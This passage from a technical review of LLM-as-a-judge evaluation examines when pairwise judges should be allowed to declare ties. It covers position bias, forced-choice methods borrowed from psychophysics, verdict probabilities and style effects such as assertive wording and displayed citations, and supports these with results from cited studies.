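Gemma tied on almost 44% of the pairs but was right on 89% of the rest. Yu and colleagues conclude that these models rarely rate a bad passage above a good one, and that most of their errors come from failing to detect a difference. Ties were more common when both passages were relevant and differed only in grade, which supports this conclusion. But the models also reversed their verdicts on nearly a third of the easiest pairs, which set the most relevant passages against irrelevant ones.

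The 89% overstates how well Gemma judged, because it was right only 72% of the time in a single showing. A judge with that accuracy and independent errors in the two orders would pick the same answer both times on 60% of the pairs and be right on 87% of those. Most of the apparent reliability therefore comes from requiring an answer to win twice, which filters out many of the errors.

In about three quarters of the ties, the judge gave its choice a probability above 95% in both orders, although the two choices contradicted each other. An evaluator looking at these probabilities would have seen no sign of uncertainty, whereas human raters who call a tie out of caution know that they are unsure.

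The smallest model had the lowest tie rate and the largest had the highest, contrary to the claim about weaker judges. The four models come from different families, so they differ in more than size. They were about equally accurate when each pair was shown only once, so the tie rates reflect differences in consistency more than differences in knowledge.

Position bias could explain the difference. Suppose a judge recognises the better passage in 47% of pairs and otherwise guesses, choosing its favourite position with some fixed probability. A probability of 73% gives almost exactly Llama's results, and 92% gives Qwen's. The more biased judge looks more accurate when it is decisive, because more of its wrong guesses cancel out and become ties. Two adjustable numbers can fit any two results, so this calculation does not prove that Qwen was more biased, but it shows that a judge can score higher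 on accuracy excluding ties without recognising the better passage more often.

Random variation also produces such ties. When Casu and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the same pairs twice in the same order, it changed its verdict on 116 of 438. A rule that records reversals as ties would record many of these changes as ties, even for a judge with no position bias. An evaluator can estimate how many by repeating a sample of prompts without swapping the answers. The evaluator should also keep both original verdicts instead of storing only "tie".

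### Whether weaker judges tie more

The PRIMEAPE data allow a more direct comparison, because the judges could declare a tie and saw every pair in both orders. The table covers eight of the twelve judges. The middle column shows how often the judge's verdict matched the annotator's, averaged over criteria and languages. The last column shows how often the judge chose the answer in the same position in both orders, which many evaluators would record as a tie.

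| Judge | Matches the annotator | Same position wins in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.0% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.5% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.2% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8% | 41.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 25.7% | 23.1% |

Weaker judges mostly had more reversals. The effect of size is clearest within a model family. The reversal rate was 49% for the small Qwen2.5 model and 12% for the large one, and 42% for the smaller Llama 3.1 model and 26% for the larger. Phi-4-mini is an exception, with the lowest agreement in the table but fewer reversals than GPT-4o-mini. Its reversal rate is less certain because it gave readable verdicts in both orders for only about half of the comparisons.

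The weaker judges declared too few ties. A judge that called every comparison a tie would have matched the annotators 47.7% of the time, more often than five of the twelve judges did. The three smallest models lost some points because the software could not read some of their verdicts, but GPT-4o-mini had almost no unreadable verdicts. On the safety of Yoruba answers, the annotator saw a tie in 92.5% of pairs, but GPT-4o-mini and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models almost always picked a winner and matched the annotator only 6% of the time.

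Stronger judges also declared too few ties. Mikhailov and colleagues looked at the comparisons in which the five best judges agreed with each other but not with the annotator. In 57% of them, the judges had picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie. A majority vote among the judges would not correct these errors.

Whether weaker judges tie more therefore depends on what the evaluator counts as a tie. In this comparison, they generally produced more ties if reversals are included, but they declared too few when the prompt allowed them to call a tie.

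Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 was similarly reluctant to call ties. They used 5,103 comparisons from Search Arena, a public site where users compare answers from models that can search the web. Users called 20.5% of the pairs ties and said that both answers were bad in another 11.4%. GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% ties. In 1,102 comparisons, it chose the answer that the user had rejected, compared with 817 for the method of counting facts.

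The prompt probably explains part of GPT-4.1's low tie rate, since it described a tie as two answers that cite the same sources and give nearly identical information. Counting facts led to fewer reversals mainly because it tied more often, so GPT-4.1's extra reversals don't mean it was worse at telling the answers apart. When both the user and the method picked a winner, GPT-4.1 agreed with the user about 68% of the time and fact counting about 70%. Of all the pairs in which users had a clear preference, GPT-4.1 agreed with them on 2,298 and fact counting on 1,862.

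None of the four studies behind these tie rates compares experts and non-experts on the same pairs, so they cannot show whether less qualified people declare ties more often. Search Arena users declared ties more often than PRIMEAPE annotators did when judging overall quality, but the two groups judged different answers under different rules, and the Search Arena users did not have to check anything or explain their votes.

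### What people mean by a tie

Expert raters can use ties precisely. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) had people with a strong background in mathematics compare solutions to competition problems. The solutions had already passed a check for correctness, so the raters compared other qualities, such as elegance and how much calculation a solution required. In one pair, both solutions reached the answer the same way, but one used 491 words and the other 987. Two raters, working separately, both called the longer one more verbose and declared a tie on the other four qualities.

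Petrov and colleagues conclude from reading such cases that ties "mostly indicate closeness rather than indecision", but they base this on selected examples and did not measure a rate. The annotators agreed much less about verbosity when two solutions were wordy in different places. Model judges may also be less likely than the annotators to call two similar solutions equal. When two other solutions to the same problem were nearly identical, both annotators called them equal in the amount of calculation required, but the model judge preferred one.

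People also differ in how large a difference they need to see before they name a winner. In Casu and colleagues' comparison, 63% of the disagreements between annotators were between a tie and a preference. That is weak evidence on its own, because the share would be about 54% for two people who each called a tie 23% of the time and otherwise picked a winner at random. The better evidence is that the annotators agreed well when both picked a winner, averaging 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They seem to have agreed on which answers were better, but not on when a difference was too small to count. Some may instead have missed differences that others saw. Casu and colleagues did not ask for reasons, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

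The PRIMEAPE annotations suggest that such personal thresholds can matter a lot. Annotators rated the two answers equally natural in 95.1% of the French pairs, 12.8% of the Spanish pairs and 2.5% of the Hindi pairs. The prompts were translations of the same 20 instructions, and the same five models wrote the answers, so real differences in naturalness are unlikely to explain the gap. Only one annotator labelled each pair before another person reviewed it, so a few people's habits could shape the results for a whole language.

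Other differences between languages may reflect real differences in the answers. Annotators rated the two answers equally truthful in 98.8% of the Spanish pairs but only 28.0% of the Yoruba ones, and models may well make more factual errors in Yoruba because they have far less Yoruba text to learn from. The labels alone don't show how much of the gap is due to the answers and how much to the annotators. It would help to have several people judge the same pairs and to brief them with examples of differences that are too small to count.

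### Checking a judge's ties

An evaluator can check how reliable a judge's ties are by testing the judge on pairs whose correct verdict is known. The test measures how often the judge ties on same-content pairs, where a tie is correct, and on control pairs, where a tie is wrong.

Suppose a judge calls a tie on 90% of the same-content pairs and 5% of the control pairs. If half the pairs in the real evaluation are equal, about 95% of its ties will be correct. Another judge calls a tie on 45% of the same-content pairs and 40% of the control pairs. Only 53% of its ties will be correct, so a tie from this judge is almost no evidence that the answers are equal. The judges' overall tie rates would be 47.5% and 42.5%, and an evaluator who looked only at those rates would hardly notice a difference.

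The test pairs should be about as difficult as the real ones, because a judge that detects a wrong capital city may still miss a flawed proof. For open-ended prompts, where the right verdict is seldom known in advance, the evaluator can give a sample of the ties to several better-informed judges with references or source documents. If they agree on a winner, the original judge missed a difference. If they also call the answers equal, the tie was probably correct. If they split, the correct verdict is uncertain. The evaluator can also ask the original judge to pick a winner in the same pairs, in case it noticed a difference but considered it too small or doubtful to report.

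## Requiring a preference

A judge that calls two answers equal may still slightly prefer one. Forcing a choice lets the evaluator collect that preference from every judge, even the cautious ones. The format comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, and its benefits and faults there largely apply to comparing answers. Comparing answers also adds a problem, because a judge that has to guess can choose based on style.

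### Where forced choice comes from

In a typical psychophysical experiment, a person lifts two weights and says which is heavier. Gustav Fechner, who founded the field in the nineteenth century, also let people answer that they could not tell. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) reports that most early researchers did the same. The third option fell out of use when signal detection theory arrived, which separates how well a person detects a difference from how readily they report one.

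People differ in how sure they want to be before they name a winner. Suppose the true difference between the weights is 1, and two people sense it equally well, each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The bold person names a winner when the difference they sense exceeds 0.5 in either direction, and the cautious person only when it exceeds 1.5.

| Person and format | Names the heavier weight | Undecided | Names the lighter weight |
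|---|---|---|---|
| Bold, three options | 69% | 24% | 7% |
| Cautious, three options | 31% | 69% | under 1% |
| Either one, forced choice | 84% | not offered | 16% |

With three options, the bold person identifies the heavier weight more than twice as often as the other, though their senses are equally good. When both have to choose and follow their impression, they score the same because their private thresholds no longer matter.

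The drawback of requiring a preference is that it produces a lot of lucky guesses. *Are you sure?*, a paper on vision testing, calls forced choice the gold standard for accurate measurement but notes that it takes about twice as many trials as asking people whether they saw something.

Forced choice also removes the threshold only if people who are unsure guess each position equally often. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* explains that someone who tends to say "first" when unsure will look too accurate whenever the first answer is the right one. *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning* describes a subtler habit, in which people's choices depend on earlier trials, with some people avoiding the position that was correct last time. This habit can affect a human rater working through a long list, but not a model judge that sees each pair in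 a fresh conversation.

### The case for an "undecided" option

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana want the third option back. They point out that researchers contradict themselves. Researchers assume that people sometimes notice no difference when the question is whether two stimuli are the same or different. But when the question is which stimulus is stronger, they use a theory in which people always notice a difference, yet tell participants to guess if they notice none.

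Guessing also hides why a person chose as they did. In García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana's model, a person chooses the first stimulus if the perceived difference falls below a lower boundary, chooses the second if it exceeds an upper boundary, and is undecided in between. The boundaries need not be equally far from zero, so a person may need a smaller perceived difference to choose one position than the other. If people have only two options, their guesses are counted together with their other choices. Adding an "undecided" option gives the analyst a count of undecided responses, which helps in estimating the boundaries separately from the person's perception. In simulations, the three-option format gave more accurate estimates.

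*Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods* gives an example of the confusion from the measurement of visual illusions. An observer who guesses in favour of one location when unsure produces the same data as one who sees the stimulus there as stronger.

Other evidence counts against the proposed model. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* fitted it to 19 sets of biased choices, and a simpler model with no undecided region did better on 18 of them. But the participants had only two options, so the result does not show whether they would have used a third.

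This confusion matters more when a judge compares answers than when someone compares weights. Two weights in an experiment usually differ in little besides heaviness and position, while two answers differ in many visible ways. A judge who sees no difference in quality but has to pick one may choose the more assertive answer, which gives the same verdict as a judge who thinks that answer is better. Model judges have used assertive wording to break ties this way. The experimenter also knows which weight is heavier and can check the guesses, but an evaluator using open-ended prompts usually has no answer key.

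### Ranking models from forced choices

Even so, forced choices can rank models well. Remeli and Hardt gave their judges no tie option, although in about 58% of the comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong.

Remeli and Hardt compared 10 to 27 models on each of five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), GSM8K (school mathematics), BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) and SimpleQA. They ranked the models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The rank correlation with accuracy was above 0.9 (1 means the same order) on every benchmark except SimpleQA. On GSM8K and BBH, 20% to 30% of the possible comparisons were enough.

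Dropping models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's had made the task easier, but only slightly, at least on GSM8K. Restoring those models there raised the number of models from 27 to 41 and lowered a stricter rank correlation only from 0.85 to 0.82.

SimpleQA was the hardest test because most of the judges knew few of the answers. The table compares forced comparison with direct grading, in which the judge marked each answer alone. The last two columns show the percentage of model pairs that each method put in the wrong order. A random order would be expected to get 50% wrong. These percentages are calculated from the published correlations, except those for gpt-oss-20b.

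| Judge | Judge's own accuracy | Forced comparison | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3% | 9% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.6% | 38% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 15% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 20% | 38% |
| Phi-4 | 4.5% | 42% | 74% |

Remeli and Hardt conclude that comparison is more robust than direct grading when the judge is weak, since it did better for three of the four weak judges. But 11 models make only 55 pairs, so the gap for gpt-oss-120b is about one pair, and Phi-4's ranking was poor even with comparisons. Most of the evidence for their conclusion therefore comes from gpt-oss-20b. Direct grading was better for o3, which knew many of the answers.

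The two methods also faced slightly different tasks. Some models often declined to answer, and the accuracy ranking counted only the questions they attempted. When Phi-4 graded answers directly, it marked 77% of the declined answers as incorrect, which lowered cautious models in its ranking. Remeli and Hardt left declined answers out of the comparisons, so Phi-4 could not make that mistake there.

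Gemma was the exception among the weak judges. When it graded answers directly, it accepted 91% of attempted answers, but it rejected 8% to 22% of those from the three least accurate models and only 1% to 2% of those from the three most accurate. Remeli and Hardt regard this as a fortunate pattern of errors. The same pattern would also arise if Gemma could spot only the most obvious mistakes and the weakest models made more of them.

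### What the judge used when correctness did not help

The more accurate model tended to win even when both answers were right or both were wrong, so these comparisons still carried information about the models. When Remeli and Hardt ranked the models using only these comparisons, they put 16% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 10% when they used all the verdicts.

One reason was that some models failed to stop after their final answer. They repeated a phrase, or invented further questions and answered those too. A language model flagged this fault in 65% of the BBH answers, with rates from 0% for GPT-4o to 98% for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B.

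To test whether repetition itself influenced the verdict, Remeli and Hardt took 500 pairs without any and added three more copies of the question and answer to one of the two answers. The judge, o3, had originally chosen answer A in 65% of the pairs. That share fell to 29% when A contained the repetition and rose to 81% when B did. On 108 pairs with exactly one correct answer, the repetition had no clear effect. The difference between adding it to A and adding it to B was seven percentage points, and the confidence interval ran from 21 points to 6 points in the opposite direction.

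o3 mostly judged by correctness when it could, and otherwise used a visible flaw to choose. This made the ranking more accurate because weaker models had the flaw more often. Favoring assertive wording would help only if the more accurate models were also more assertive. If a weak model had learned to sound certain, as the imitation models of 2023 had, favoring assertive wording would raise its rank.

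Style correction had a small effect, but this does not settle the question, because Remeli and Hardt did not correct for assertive wording. They corrected for length, headings, bold text and lists, and separately for a preference for the judge's own model family. They also did not test models trained to win comparisons, or compare forced choice with a format that allows ties, since even their direct grader had to guess rather than abstain. Their results support using a weak judge to compare answers, but not withholding the tie option.

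### Differences that scores hide

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) helps separate those two decisions. GPT-5 first scored each answer from 0 to 100, then compared the same answers directly, and it could still declare a tie. The 7,000 pairs were answers to Chatbot Arena prompts, and stored reference scores determined which answer in each pair was better.

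| Method | Ties | Share of the possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

The last column measures how much the judge's choices improved on choosing at random. If always picking the better answer would raise average quality by ten points, picking by separate scores would raise it by about two and picking by comparison by about six.

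GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, so many different answers received the same number. On 3,662 pairs with tied scores but different reference scores, it named a winner in 97.9% of the comparisons and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66% for the smallest differences in reference score to 94% for the largest. GPT-5 could therefore tell many of these answers apart, even though it had given them the same score.

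The prompt allowed ties, so comparing the answers was enough to reveal these preferences without forcing a choice. The overall improvement is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. The reference scores also only approximate quality. When the task was to choose the best of four answers under a strict computation limit, comparing every pair did worse than scoring, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5.

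Landesberg also tested a cruder way to break ties, using answer length to adjust the scores of five judges. This produced more decisions and slightly better choices, recovering 2.6 percentage points more of the possible improvement. But when the adjusted scores and the reference both gave a winner, they agreed 3.7 points less often than before the adjustment.

### Unstable winners

A winner can also change when the judge sees the pair again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two good answers on each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, 13.6% of the votes differed from the most common verdict. The instability was concentrated in a few tasks. The average was 2.9% for about half of the tasks, but the rate was above 20% for 28% of them and reached 56% in one case. It could exceed 50% because the judges could also choose a tie, so allowing ties did not make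 the verdicts stable.

Repeating the comparison and taking the most common verdict helps, but each additional vote helps less. One vote matched the 50-vote verdict 86.6% of the time, three votes about 90%, and 11 votes 95%. For the less stable half of the tasks, reaching 90% agreement took 15 votes, and 50 votes were not enough to reach 95%. The tasks were few and the answers were deliberately close in quality, so these figures are a rough guide to difficult comparisons and too pessimistic for easy ones.

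Setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose its most probable output, cut the average disagreement to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. But a single prompt may give a misleadingly stable verdict. Two prompts with the same meaning led to different most common verdicts in 5 of 20 tests, and the two judges agreed on only 22 of the 29 tasks. Matching the 50-vote verdict also does not show that the verdict is right.

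### Noise averages out, style does not

More votes make the result of a comparison more precise, but they do not change what it measures. The equation for the perceived difference shows why. Suppose two answers are equally good, the noise has a standard deviation of 2, and one answer has a style advantage of 1 because it sounds more confident. In a forced choice, the probability that it wins is

P(confident answer wins) = Φ(1/2) ≈ 0.69

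where Φ(x) is the probability that a value from a standard bell curve is below x. The confident answer wins about 69% of the votes, however many the evaluator collects. If the other answer were half a unit better, the confident one would still win about 60%.

Taking the majority of several votes increases the confident answer's advantage. It wins about 91% of the time with 11 independent votes and over 99% with 51. An evaluator could mistake that consistency for strong evidence of quality. If all of a model's answers had this style advantage, its Bradley-Terry score would be 0.81 higher than that of an equally good rival, which is 140 points on the Elo scale.

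A tie option only partly helps. If the judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference is below 1 in either direction, the confident answer wins 50% of the votes, loses 16% and ties 34%. Counting each tie as half a win gives it a 67% share, almost the same as before. Excluding ties raises its share to 76%.

The noise averages out only if it varies independently from vote to vote. If a judge always misreads a technical term the same way, collecting more of its votes won't correct the error. Using new prompts and different judges can average out such errors, but it won't remove a preference for confident wording that the judges share.

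### When more than one verdict is reasonable

Forcing a single verdict can also mislead an evaluator who is choosing between judges. The evaluator usually collects human verdicts and picks the judge that agrees with them most often. But for some items, a person may consider more than one verdict reasonable because the instructions or context leave room for interpretation. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*.

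Suppose a comment is toxic on one reading and harmless on another, and both the human rater and the model judge identify both readings. When they have to pick one label, the human picks "toxic" 90% of the time and the judge 10%. If they choose independently, they will agree on 18% of such comments, even though they identify the same readings. A judge that is worse at identifying the readings but leans towards "toxic" would agree with the human more often.

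Guerdan and colleagues therefore let raters select every label that could reasonably apply. They tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factuality. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most with the raters when they had to pick one label. When they could select several, Mistral Small came first, although it had ranked seventh of eight under the usual method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions were 30% less consistent with the raters' decisions than Mistral Small's were. This was among the largest gaps they found, so the difference may be smaller on other tasks.

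They also proved, within their model of how people choose, that no analysis can recover the full set of acceptable labels from single choices unless raters are told what to do when several apply. For a yes-or-no question, the solution is to add a "maybe" option with an instruction to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

A tie option may not be enough in pairwise judgement. One answer may be more accurate and the other easier to follow, so either could reasonably win depending on what "better" means, and calling them equal would be inaccurate. The evaluator can name a single criterion or let raters mark both verdicts as defensible. The second approach is particularly useful for the sample of human verdicts that the evaluator uses to test a judge.

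### Using verdict probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each possible verdict before it returns one, and some providers let users see these probabilities. When the model is required to pick a winner, users can check whether that winner was far ahead or barely ahead, which they can't tell from the verdict alone.

The probabilities are most useful when swapping the order of the answers changes which one the judge picks. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 95% chance of being better in one order, but only 40% in the other. An evaluator who looked only at the winners would record a contradiction. Averaging the probabilities gives A 67.5%, so A wins, though not by much.

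Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had Llama-3.1-8B judge pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark where the better answer in each pair is known. The model judged each pair with the answers in both orders. Accuracy was 56.7% when they chose a verdict for each order and then combined the two, and 73.1% when they combined the probabilities before choosing a verdict. The first method counted contradictory verdicts as ties worth half a point, so much of the gain came from resolving those ties.

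The resulting winners were right more often, but treating them as certain made the predictions less well calibrated. The evaluator should therefore keep the average probability as well as the winner. This also applies to scores. In 92 of 120 cases across formats and judges, averaging over the probabilities was more accurate than taking the most probable verdict.

Wang, Zhang and Choi also compared scales with two, three and five options; only the last two included a tie. With written reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 74.2% on RewardBench with two options, 73.2% with three and 70.0% with five. Forced choice scored highest, but every pair in the test had a winner, so a tie could never be the right verdict. A fair test of the tie option would need pairs of equally good answers.

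Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict can make its probabilities less informative. In experiments, brief written reasoning made the probabilities more extreme for every judge and format measured. On direct comparisons, leaving out the reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 88.6% to 90.5% but lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B from 74.2% to 68.6%, so evaluators should test both versions.

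Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, used a similar method to make verdicts consistent with each other. They added up the judge's probability of each verdict (win, tie or loss) across both orders and chose the verdict with the highest total. They then checked sets of five answers for contradictions, meaning either circular preferences or cases where the judge called A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C. With Llama-3.1-70B, the share of sets with a contradiction fell from 15.2% to 4.4%. Agreement with human-checked verdicts rose only from 80.4% to 81.6%.

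A judge can contradict itself less without judging better. For example, one that always preferred the longer answer would almost never contradict itself. The pattern with two ties is also not always a mistake. A judge that uses ties sensibly will sometimes produce it, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

TrustJudge also lets the evaluator declare a tie whenever the gap between the two most probable verdicts is below a chosen limit. The evaluator can change this limit later without collecting new judgements, whereas a judge's own threshold for calling a tie is fixed once it has returned its verdict. The probabilities still need checking, since some small judges have given one answer a probability above 95%, then given the other answer more than 95% when the order was reversed.

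### When to allow a tie

Forced choice works well for ranking models over many prompts. It records small preferences that cautious judges would otherwise not report, and random errors in individual verdicts mostly cancel out. It works best if the models write in similar styles or the evaluator controls for style.

A tie option is better when someone will act on the verdict for a single pair, because a forced choice between two equally good answers would mislead them. It is also better when many pairs are likely to be equal on the chosen criterion. In the multilingual comparison that found ties on 95% of pairs for safety, forcing a choice would have produced mostly arbitrary winners. A reward model trained on such winners would learn from them as if they were real preferences.

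A tie option is useful only if the judge's ties are reliable on pairs where the correct verdict is known. Human raters also need a separate option for pairs they cannot judge. A judge that never declares a tie when two outputs have the same content is still making forced choices, even with a tie option.

### Running a forced-choice comparison

The evaluator should name one criterion in the prompt, such as correctness, and require the judge to choose even if the difference seems very small. The evaluator can then ask separately how strong the preference is, to distinguish a clear win from a guess without letting a cautious judge avoid the choice. If the provider does not show verdict probabilities, the evaluator can ask the judge how likely it is that answer A is better. In Landesberg's tests, such estimates were better calibrated than the model's internal probabilities, with an average error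 of 0.12 compared with 0.27.

The judge should see every pair in both orders. If the two verdicts conflict and there are no probabilities to average, each answer can receive half a win, which avoids picking a winner arbitrarily.

To judge one pair, the evaluator can start with a few votes in each order and add more if they disagree, up to a limit set in advance. If the votes are still close to even at the limit, the evaluator should report the pair as unresolved. To rank models, it is usually better to use the same budget on new prompts. Repeating a pair reduces only the error from the judge's randomness, while a new prompt also reduces the chance that the selection of questions favoured one model.

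Finally, the evaluator should mix in same-content pairs that look like the real ones. If the assertive version wins 140 of 200 such pairs (70%, with a margin of error of about six points), wording alone could explain why an assertive model wins 70% of its real comparisons against a hedging rival. A win rate of 85% would be hard to explain by wording alone, provided the same-content pairs differ in assertiveness at least as much as the real answers do.

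## Removing style before or during the comparison

Same-content pairs measure how much style affects a judge's verdicts but don't reduce the effect. An evaluator can try to reduce it by telling the judge to ignore style, having the judge assess each answer alone before comparing them, or rewriting both answers into a common form. Any of these methods can also hide real differences in quality, so the evaluator has to measure that loss as well as any reduction in the effect of style.

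### Telling the judge to ignore style

Asking judges in general terms to be fair is not enough to remove the effect of style. Tripathi and colleagues told judges to assess only whether answers followed certain formatting rules, to ignore length and order, and to be as objective as possible. The judges still tended to prefer the more assertive of two answers that followed the rules equally well.

Naming the unwanted feature works better. Yin and colleagues attached invented citations to wrong answers and warned the judges about this kind of cue. Accuracy rose from 79% to 91% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 71% to 83% for gpt-oss-120b and from 51% to 75% for Gemma 4 26B. These gains were larger than those from having the judges review their own verdicts afterwards. A similar warning about formatting lowered each judge's accuracy by less than one percentage point. One answer in every pair was wrong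 and the judges had to pick a winner, so this test could not show whether a warning makes judges overlook smaller differences.

In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) measured that drawback with a benchmark called TraceJudgeBench. In each pair, only one answer displays citations. Most of the questions come from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, and some come from FinQA, which requires calculations from financial reports.

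In 200 of the HotpotQA pairs, the two answers had the same content, but one also displayed sources. Asked which was better overall, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer 85.8% of the time and called a tie in the remaining 14.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 50.9% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Length does not explain this, because when one answer had padding instead of citations, all three judges preferred the unpadded answer in more than 92% of comparisons. With source titles alone, GPT-5.5 chose the answer that had them 59% of the time.

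Whether this is a fault depends on the task. Sources are part of the quality of a research report that readers need to check. But in these pairs, the display only repeated evidence already in the answer. When given strict instructions to ignore the display, all three judges correctly called every pair a tie.

To see what else such instructions remove, Zhao and colleagues built 100 pairs with a real but moderate difference in quality. Both answers reached the same correct conclusion, but the answer with citations left out a necessary step. In one pair, the question was where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both answers gave Coahuila, Mexico, and evidence about a group called the Mascogos, but only the plain answer explained that the Mascogos descend from the Black Seminoles. Two annotators, working separately, both preferred the plain answer in 91 pairs and called the other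 nine ties.

The judges then compared these answers under five increasingly strict prompts. The table summarises each prompt and gives the percentage of comparisons in which the judge chose the more complete answer.

| Step | Instruction | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose the better answer overall, or a tie | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| 2 | Do not prefer an answer merely because it looks cited or sourced | 100.0 | 97.5 | 96.5 |
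| 3 | Ignore citations, length and polish unless they affect correctness or add necessary information | 99.0 | 91.0 | 82.5 |
| 4 | Judge correctness first, then use completeness of support or specific reasoning to break ties, but never presentation | 99.0 | 71.5 | 79.0 |
| 5 | Prefer an answer only if it is more correct, and call a tie if only the support, reasoning or presentation differs | 2.0 | 11.0 | 15.0 |

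The last step is a stress test that tells the judge to call a tie when both answers reach the same correct conclusion, even if one is better supported. Zhao and colleagues do not recommend it as a working prompt. Almost all the lost verdicts became ties, so the low scores of 2% to 15% mostly show that the judges followed the instruction.

The results at the fourth step are more worrying, because that prompt explicitly allows a verdict based on better support. Claude called a tie on 42 of the 100 pairs in one order or both. The annotators had called a tie on only five of those 42, so most of Claude's ties missed a difference that people could see. The small open-weight model Gemma 3 12B was affected even more. It chose the better answer 97% of the time at the third step and 43% at the fourth.

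The loss also depends on the material. In 50 FinQA pairs, the worse answer skipped a step in a calculation. With the fourth prompt, Claude still chose the better answer 94% of the time, but DeepSeek only 46%. Rewording the third and fourth prompts changed Claude's results by no more than three points. When another version of the prompt required a tie whenever the final answers matched, Claude called every pair a tie. An evaluator who wants the judge to notice incomplete reasoning therefore has to avoid instructions that prevent it from preferring an answer on those grounds.

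These results favour a mild warning. Without a warning, the judges chose the better answer in at least 99.5% of the moderate pairs, so citations did not outweigh a clear difference in quality. They did matter in another 100 pairs where the answers were nearly equal. In these, the plain answer was only slightly more specific, and the annotators nearly always called a tie. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer in 50.5% of these comparisons, DeepSeek in 24.5% and Claude in 10.0%. With the second step's short warning, all three figures fell to zero. The same warning lowered accuracy on the moderate pairs by at most three percentage points.

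However, the plain answer was better in every moderate pair, so an evaluator who adopts such a warning should also test it on pairs in which the cited answer is better.

### Assessing each answer alone first

A judge that sees one answer at a time cannot favor whichever looks more impressive. Tripathi and colleagues tested judges on pairs of equally good answers. The judges gave both answers the same score 85% to 93% of the time when they assessed them separately, but called only 2% to 7% of the pairs ties when they compared the answers directly.

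This stability can also mean that the judge misses real differences, since it often gives the same score to answers of different quality when it scores them separately. Separate scoring also doesn't hide an answer's tone. In Lee and colleagues' test, GPT-4o accepted far fewer correct answers when they were hedged, even though it graded each one alone and had the reference answer.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested separate scoring and direct comparison on two kinds of pairs. The 319 adversarial pairs each contain one answer that follows the prompt and another that looks good but departs from it. The 1,131 ordinary comparisons come from MT-Bench. The researchers also tested a combined method, called PREPAIR, which works as follows:

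1. The judge sees the prompt and answer A, and writes a short assessment.
2. In a separate call, it does the same for answer B.
3. It then sees both answers and both assessments, and picks a winner.

The table shows how often the judge's verdict matched the human one, in percentages.

| Judge | Adversarial: separate scores | Adversarial: direct comparison | Adversarial: PREPAIR | Ordinary: separate scores | Ordinary: direct comparison | Ordinary: PREPAIR |
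|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 52.3 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

Direct comparison did worse on the adversarial pairs and better on the ordinary ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human verdict on only 36% of the adversarial pairs, which is worse than guessing.

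Jeong and colleagues read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 correctly described the weakness of the answer the judge had chosen. In another case, the prompt asked for an example of artificial intelligence, and one answer described a robot vacuum cleaner while the other listed many applications. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the two directly, it chose the list for its breadth. When it assessed the list alone, it criticized it because the prompt had asked for one example, and it then chose the vacuum cleaner.

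Seeing the answers separately appears to matter more than writing an assessment of each. When the six judges wrote the same kind of assessment with both answers in view, five gained at most about 2.5 percentage points over direct comparison on the adversarial pairs.

Jeong and colleagues report that PREPAIR gave an average improvement of 24.48% on those pairs, but this is a relative figure. The average gain is about 11 percentage points and comes mostly from weaker judges. For GPT-4o, the gain is one pair out of 319. On ordinary pairs, PREPAIR lowered the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini by about three points.

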